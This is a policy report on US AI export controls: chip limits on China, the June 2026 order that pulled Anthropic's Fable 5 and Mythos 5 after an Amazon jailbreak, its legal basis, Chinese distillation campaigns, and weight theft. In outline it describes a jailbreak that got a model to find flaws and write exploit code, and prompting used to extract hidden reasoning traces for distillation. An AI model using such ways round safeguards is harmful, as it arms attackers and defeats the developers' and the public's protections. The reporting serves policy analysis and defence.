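The United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019. AI chips also need very fast memory, which BIS has controlled since December 2024 to delay China's development of advanced AI (Squire Patton Boggs, 2024). Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026 and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest.

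Huawei has also got round the controls by using shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished processors, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to the Institute for Progress. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data centre services company Introl, estimated that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026 and that Chinese memory would be enough for at most half of them.

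### Does computing power limit Chinese developers?

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones. Researchers it cites calculated that the shortage of computing power alone should put Chinese models 13 months behind. The Institute for Progress attributes much of the difference to distillation, which it estimates closes about half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would.

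These estimates fit a rule that every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time. If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months and a fourfold increase is worth six and a half.

By the same rule, large chip sales would help Chinese developers a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that a million H200s would raise the AI computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. That is 3.5 times as much, or 1.8 doublings, which would be worth nearly six months. The real gain would be smaller, because Chinese companies already have smuggled and rented chips. The rule is also rough, because nobody can observe what these companies would have achieved with all the chips they wanted.

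The companies' purchases are more direct evidence that computing power is scarce. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards to use for AI. These cards are made for gaming and design, and fall just under the export limits. Companies with enough chips designed for AI would have little reason to do this.

### Do fewer chips weaken a foreign military?

Many military tasks need little computing power. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A server with eight H20s, which Nvidia sold freely in China until April 2025, has 768 gigabytes of memory, so an army unit can run the model on a single machine. Drones need even less. The Russian V2U carried an Nvidia processor despite the embargo on Russia, and chips small enough for an attack drone usually fall well below BIS's TPP limits.

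A Chinese company may still rent 750 H200 chips abroad without a licence, which can be enough even to train a small model. Meta trained Llama 13B, the model that PLA researchers adapted, on about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which takes about 8 × 10^22 operations by a standard rule of thumb. At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H200s could do that in about three days.

Supporters of the controls are more concerned with future models. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said chip sales were about "the future of military warfare". The PLA adopts models that civilian companies have already trained, so slowing those companies should slow the PLA too. Hacking ability jumped from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, and delaying such a model by a few months could help by giving defenders time to fix flaws.

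They also argue that armies will want to run many copies of a model at once, which takes a lot of chips. That need is plausible for monitoring a whole population, but less so for hacking. At the price UK AISI gave for a long attack with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an intelligence service could afford thousands of attempts.

The case for the controls is therefore much stronger for advanced cyber operations, which depend on a recent model, than for drones, translation or propaganda. Even for cyber operations, the evidence is indirect, because it concerns civilian developers and does not show that a chip shortage has delayed any particular PLA system.

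### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics have warned from the start that the controls would help Chinese chipmakers. In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress relayed a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods. BIS replied that it shared the concern and would keep the controls as focused as possible. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, and its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that shutting the company out would benefit Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the H200 decision by saying that sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

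The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* describes a letter in which Moolenaar disputed the evidence for Huawei's progress. He argued that Huawei's gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip was likely to be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories.

Beijing's response to the H200 offer also weakens the critics' case. The Chinese government held up imports of the chip to protect its own industry, which could not make one as good. It evidently wants self-sufficiency whether or not the US lets Nvidia sell to China, so relaxing the controls would not remove the incentive to build Chinese chips. The controls have probably brought Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, but Huawei's output currently depends more on chipmaking machines and memory than on demand.

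Lost Chinese sales could still hurt American chipmakers by leaving them less to spend on research. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue because it has a backlog of orders from other customers, but that could change if demand elsewhere fell.

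## Export controls on access to American models

Limiting China's supply of chips does not stop a Chinese hacker from opening an account with an American AI company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to restrict such access too, using export law written for goods, software and technical information. It ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreigners, but withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

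### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and CAISI compared with GLM-5.2, is a separate, earlier model.

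Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). American and British government testers had also helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

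Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials on the evening of 11 June that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

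At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. A second letter lifted the licence requirement for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered only Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, so it was the first to return, for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its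 new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 returned more slowly, and Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other Glasswing partners could have it, although the legal requirement had ended.

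### How serious was the jailbreak?

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its filters were meant to block. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused.

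Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable. If this account is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't have got from other models.

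Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but its view has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. According to Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*, the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later thought the document misleading because GPT-5.5 could do the same things. But Amazon's report showed only what its own researchers had obtained, and officials who had to decide within a day could not know whether someone else might get more from the same method.

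*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. This is the most direct link to a foreign adversary, but also the least certain. Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

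Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave the fullest official explanation to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler denied acting on a phone call and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. These accounts are compatible if officials were worried mainly about what the model could do once someone got past the safeguards.

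An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes the government's motives for the June order harder to judge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was already in court over the label. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

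### Is-informed letters and the two legal grounds

BIS normally controls exports through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which binds only that company and takes effect immediately, with no public comment. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Those letters were usually much narrower than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which covered every foreign customer. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, such letters typically concern specific customers who may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, and often come before a public rule on the same subject.

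The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter, and that no such review took place in June. BIS can therefore act within hours, without any other department having to examine the evidence or the legal argument first.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on "emerging" or "foundational" technologies essential to national security. A frontier model seems to qualify as emerging. But the section applies to exports of technology, so the government also has to show that the model is legally technology and that using it is an export.

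The second was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to a military-intelligence end use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia. The argument would be that a model able to find and exploit software flaws is valuable to a body such as the GRU, which could reach it through customers in other countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear a factual basis. But it found no precedent for using the section to control access by every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

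It is also uncertain whether a hosted model is "technology". The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name any such item. The word "models" in that definition dates from 1996 or earlier and does not refer to AI. The Biden administration's abandoned control-list entry covered a model's weights, not the running model.

Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights fit the definition best because they are the technology itself. However, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and almost nobody else.

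### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Under the EAR, an export can mean sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The law treats the second kind, called a "deemed export", as an export to that person's home country. For example, an American engineer who shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague in California may need a licence to export to China.

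Lutnick's letter covered both kinds. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights, design or source code. The government therefore has to argue that answering questions amounts to releasing the model.

BIS's earlier positions make that difficult. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting customers use software over the internet is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing.

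The government could reply that AI differs from ordinary software because customers can obtain some of the technology through distillation without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the EAR expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation may be much more practical. Even so, the distillation argument supports a control on customers who collect answers in bulk, but is much less convincing for a Canadian programmer who wants help with a few lines of code.

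Rozenshtein suggests another argument that avoids the problem. A model's answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use, say, controlled equipment for cyberattacks. Sending that answer to a foreigner would clearly be a release. But this argument would justify controlling only dangerous answers. To extend it to all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not reliably block such answers. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter also targeted the models and did not mention individual answers.

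Other laws offered no easier way to withdraw the models. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president would have had to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government direct production, not stop a company from offering a product. Christakis therefore thinks officials wanted the models offline for everyone and chose export law because it was the strongest tool they could use immediately. The order distinguished foreigners from Americans because export law does.

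### The pending bill and the abandoned lawsuit

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS clearer authority by extending the Export Control Reform Act to remote access to controlled items. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate banking committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It had not cleared the Senate by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Later that month, lawmakers were trying to add separate restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

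Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power it used in June. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already has, and only one chamber has voted for this bill. Even if it became law, the government would still have to establish that a hosted model is subject to the EAR, because the bill covers remote access to items that are. BIS's November rule on rented computing power doesn't resolve that question either, because it requires licences for the chips in a data centre and not for the use of a model.

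Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the order on 23 June. It had built its product with Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws.

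Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also worried about precedent and asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The case ended without an answer because Legion dropped its claims after the government lifted the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. BIS could send a similar letter to another developer, who would face the same uncertainty about whether the letter was lawful.

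### Who lost access

An AI company may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these shows citizenship. The check is harder still because the EAR's definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States, so Anthropic would have needed immigration records as well as passports. Its business customers would have had to identify which of their own staff were foreign persons, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to do so.

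Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. The order restricted French engineers protecting hospitals but not American cybercriminals. A Russian intelligence officer with a stolen American identity might have passed a nationality check. Anthropic already barred users in China, Russia and Iran, so the order newly excluded mostly citizens of friendly countries, along with any adversaries who had evaded the existing bans.

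The total shutdown stopped those evaders from using Fable 5, but Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. Nearly all the misuse Anthropic described in September involved those older models.

The order also risked hampering the repair of the safeguards because, as Rozenshtein noted, a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed for the work. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June removed that obstacle for Mythos 5.

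Allied governments had no warning, and politicians in several countries concluded that their nations depended too heavily on American AI. In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. According to Nolan, the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. In India, Kohli (2026) argued in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that countries needed AI of their own.

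Some Europeans called the order a "kill switch" aimed at them. Christakis disagrees, because Americans lost the models too and officials had first asked for a voluntary withdrawal that would have affected everyone. Christakis seems right about the motive, but this argument would not reassure a hospital that had lost a security tool overnight. A former American official told the New York Times it was "absurd" to sell advanced AI chips to China while stopping Canadians from using a model inside the United States.

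### Singapore subsidiaries

Since the Commerce Department lifted the order, each AI company has again decided for itself which foreign customers to accept, and these can include subsidiaries of Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report discussed by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. That list restricts what the Pentagon may buy but does not stop American companies from selling access to AI models.

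American AI companies have different access policies. Google allows use of its services in Singapore and Hong Kong, but its terms prohibit distillation. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its rules. OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation. Anthropic limits access in China and Hong Kong and has reportedly acted against Chinese users who distilled its models through Singapore subsidiaries.

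When a Tencent office in Singapore buys access to an American model, the seller sees a Singapore company and has little idea who in the parent company will use the answers. Buying through a subsidiary does not make the customer a military user, since the office may want the model for customer service or computer games.

Lutnick's order would have closed this gap, because a company incorporated in Singapore is a foreign person under the EAR. The order would have treated Alibaba's subsidiary there the same way as a Singaporean bank. On a plain reading of the definition, however, a Chinese company's subsidiary incorporated in the United States would not have been a foreign person.

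The Atlantic Council recommends checking ownership instead of nationality, and requiring resellers of access to do the same. The advice draws on its research into spyware companies, which often set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid export controls. It also suggests tracking the people who run restricted companies, since they can easily reappear under a new company name. These checks would suit the problem better than a nationality test, but they would be slow, and hidden owners could still use a front company with no visible link to China.

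### The case for the action

Officials had a plausible reason to worry about this model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so the public's protection depended on its safeguards. If someone had found a way to remove most of them, waiting for a full investigation might have given hostile states time to use it. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached.

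A government can also cut off access to a hosted model, which it cannot do with chips already shipped or weights already published. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours and restored it later. This makes mistakes easier to correct, although the disruption to customers in the meantime may be serious.

In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It might have made some of these changes anyway, since it was already working with CAISI and had doubled its safeguards research team before the launch.

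Officials also gained influence over other companies. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary testing scheme in Executive Order 14409, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A person familiar with the events described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". This influence may persuade developers to consult the government before releasing a model, but it could also make them less open about their models' weaknesses, a risk that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress raised.

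### What critics propose instead

Many critics accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Amodei had called for such a power in an essay that month, provided the law protected companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Critics object to the use of a private letter and an export law. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that BIS increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expects more rules on model releases but told a Republican member that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

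The smallest change would be for BIS to publish its reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it. BIS could also use 0Y521, a holding category in the EAR for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control there once it has worked out which technical features make a model dangerous. Every developer would then know the threshold, but the control would not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

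Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Congress should create an agency to review the security of frontier models. The agency would have emergency powers written for AI, so it could respond in proportion to a problem instead of choosing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Allied countries could eventually recognise its findings. Rasser answers the objection that industry or politicians would capture such an agency by arguing that the June process already let one company's unverified claims about another drive a government decision.

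Either approach would need a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious. Anthropic is drafting a standard for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure. Anthropic has an interest in a standard that gives this result, so government testers would need to score jailbreaks themselves.

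Other critics doubt that export controls can work here. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and should regulate it better at home. William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage other countries to develop substitutes, as happened with satellites and encryption. He also thinks loose controls let adversaries obtain American technology, and he sees no policy clearly better than innovating faster.

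*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) proposes negotiated guarantees of access for allies, combined with open-weight models that a country can run on its own computers. The guarantees would let Washington keep restricting adversaries without cutting off the British or French organisations that use the same models for defence. The open-weight models would protect allies if Washington broke its promise, but many of the best ones are Chinese.

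## Copying and theft of American models

A company with access to an American model, perhaps through a Singapore subsidiary or a false identity, can also distil it. During 2026 American companies and officials accused most of China's leading AI developers of secretly distilling American models. Stealing a model's weights would give a foreign state far more than distillation would, but is much harder.

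### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker model, the "student", on the answers of a stronger one, the "teacher". The student's developer writes prompts that cover the skills the student should learn and sends them to the teacher. It discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. Each training step adjusts the student's weights slightly, so that the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did.

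*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

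A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and is trained to favour the responses that scored well.

Copiers especially want reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers, because a model trained on them can learn the method as well as the result. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google stopped showing users Gemini's traces because it feared distillation. DeepSeek tried to get around this kind of protection by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

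Distillation never gives the copier the teacher model's weights or design. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown's CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators that distillation cannot steal a whole model but lets a developer speed up or skip parts of the work (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The copier still needs a capable model of its own to train. That model learns only the skills covered by the copier's queries, so it might come close to the teacher at programming and remain well behind at other things.

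### The accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid the source of the requests, and that the employees had written code to collect the models' answers automatically (The News).

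Later that month, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. In June it told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day.

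By September the numbers were much larger. The table combines Anthropic's February figures with those from its September threat report, as given in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
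| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |

The rise partly reflects a new practice. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, mostly in Singapore and Japan. It could use the same exchange to answer a customer and collect training data, so the totals for these two companies include requests that were not written for distillation.

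Relaying also gave military users access to Claude, apparently without their knowledge. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes a user whom Anthropic judged likely affiliated with the PLA. The user asked Moonshot's Kimi whether someone tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally, and Claude received the question. Traffic relayed through DeepSeek contained working passwords for a Russian government database, linked to a contractor for an agency with ties to Russia's Defence Ministry.

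In April Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also wrote that the well-known $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training excluded the cost of data it had acquired through distillation.

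The agencies judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. Reuters found that Chinese policy documents encourage distillation to make industrial AI cheaper but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

### Detection and replies

A single distillation prompt can look like ordinary work, such as a request to analyse data. Anthropic looks for thousands of variations on the same prompt that come from seemingly unrelated accounts and target skills valuable in training. In Alibaba's case, the accounts all used the same instruction to draw out Claude's reasoning, which let Anthropic treat them as a single campaign, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

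Anthropic identified who was responsible by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to requests. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

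Outsiders cannot inspect these records. Anthropic said other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms, and OpenAI separately linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning. The documents Reuters reviewed show, independently of the companies' claims, that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, train models on the outputs of American models. But a published paper describing this training is not evidence that the researchers used fake accounts.

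DeepSeek and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the February and June accusations, and none of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

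Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. When the US Commerce Department raised the matter at meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks distillation helps Chinese developers at least somewhat but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. The Institute for Progress estimates that it closes about half the gap.

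The number of exchanges alone does not show how much the copied material helps a developer. If the average exchange contained 1,000 words, Alibaba's 151 million would total about 150 billion words, or 3% of a training set of five trillion. But copied material can be much more useful per word than ordinary web text. Developers use it mainly in post-training, which refines a model's skills after pretraining has built its basic abilities. The Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 examples were enough to be worth training on.

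Zhipu missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who blamed part of the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This suggests that Zhipu had come to depend on the outputs of American models, though it rests on one anonymous source. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 that month and said a new design let the model match others about three or four times its size.

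Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would slow the intermediate releases that depend on post-training, while restricting chip rentals would do more to delay the pretraining of flagship models. This seems right, because distillation can considerably improve a good Chinese model, but a company without the chips and skill to pretrain a model would have little to improve.

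### Do safeguards carry over to the copy?

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, but it published no test of this. The filters and account checks around a hosted model cannot carry over, because they are programs separate from the model. The copy could learn to refuse harmful requests if its developer kept the original's refusals in the training data. The developer has no reason to keep them, and prompts about programming would produce few refusals anyway.

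A developer that copies a model can add its own safeguards. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests when CAISI tested it. Nobody outside Zhipu can tell whether the model learned to refuse from Claude or from Zhipu's own training. DeepSeek apparently used Claude to add political restrictions, by having it write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

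A model's safeguards also affect which abilities a copier can get from it. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, found the defences too hard to break and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Filters that block dangerous answers also keep those answers out of a copier's training data. They are less effective against the copying of general programming skill, which also helps in writing attacks. Nor do the filters block all copying of the newest models. The September advisory listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

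### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities at once, including those its developer has never offered to the public. Toner notes that the thief avoids months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and can modify the model freely.

Running a stolen model would take little hardware by a state's standards. Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes. A three-terabyte model would fit in the memory of three servers with eight H200 chips each.

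Because the file is so large, a developer can also gain time to notice a theft by limiting the traffic leaving the computers that store the weights. Copying three terabytes takes less than seven hours at one gigabit a second, but about four weeks at ten megabits a second.

Toner cites a 2024 RAND Corporation study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo and colleagues proposed five security levels. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level four should withstand a routine operation by a leading intelligence service, which the researchers pictured as about 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million. Level five should withstand a top-priority operation by such a service, with around 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. They thought no company could reach level five at the time, and that doing so would probably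 require help from national security agencies.

For the nearer term, they advised companies to keep fewer copies of the model weights, give fewer people access to them, and run programmes to detect insiders who might steal them.

The known thefts from American AI companies involved secrets other than the models themselves. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. These cases show that AI companies are vulnerable to theft, and that secrets about training methods can be valuable even without the models.

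None of the three thieves is known to have taken a frontier model's weights, but this is limited reassurance. Distillation has to pass through the developer's servers, where it can be detected, but the developer would have no way to detect a stolen model running on a military network.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Most of it is about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster, but section 4(c) is about protecting American models. That section gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure their most advanced technology, including against malicious distillation.

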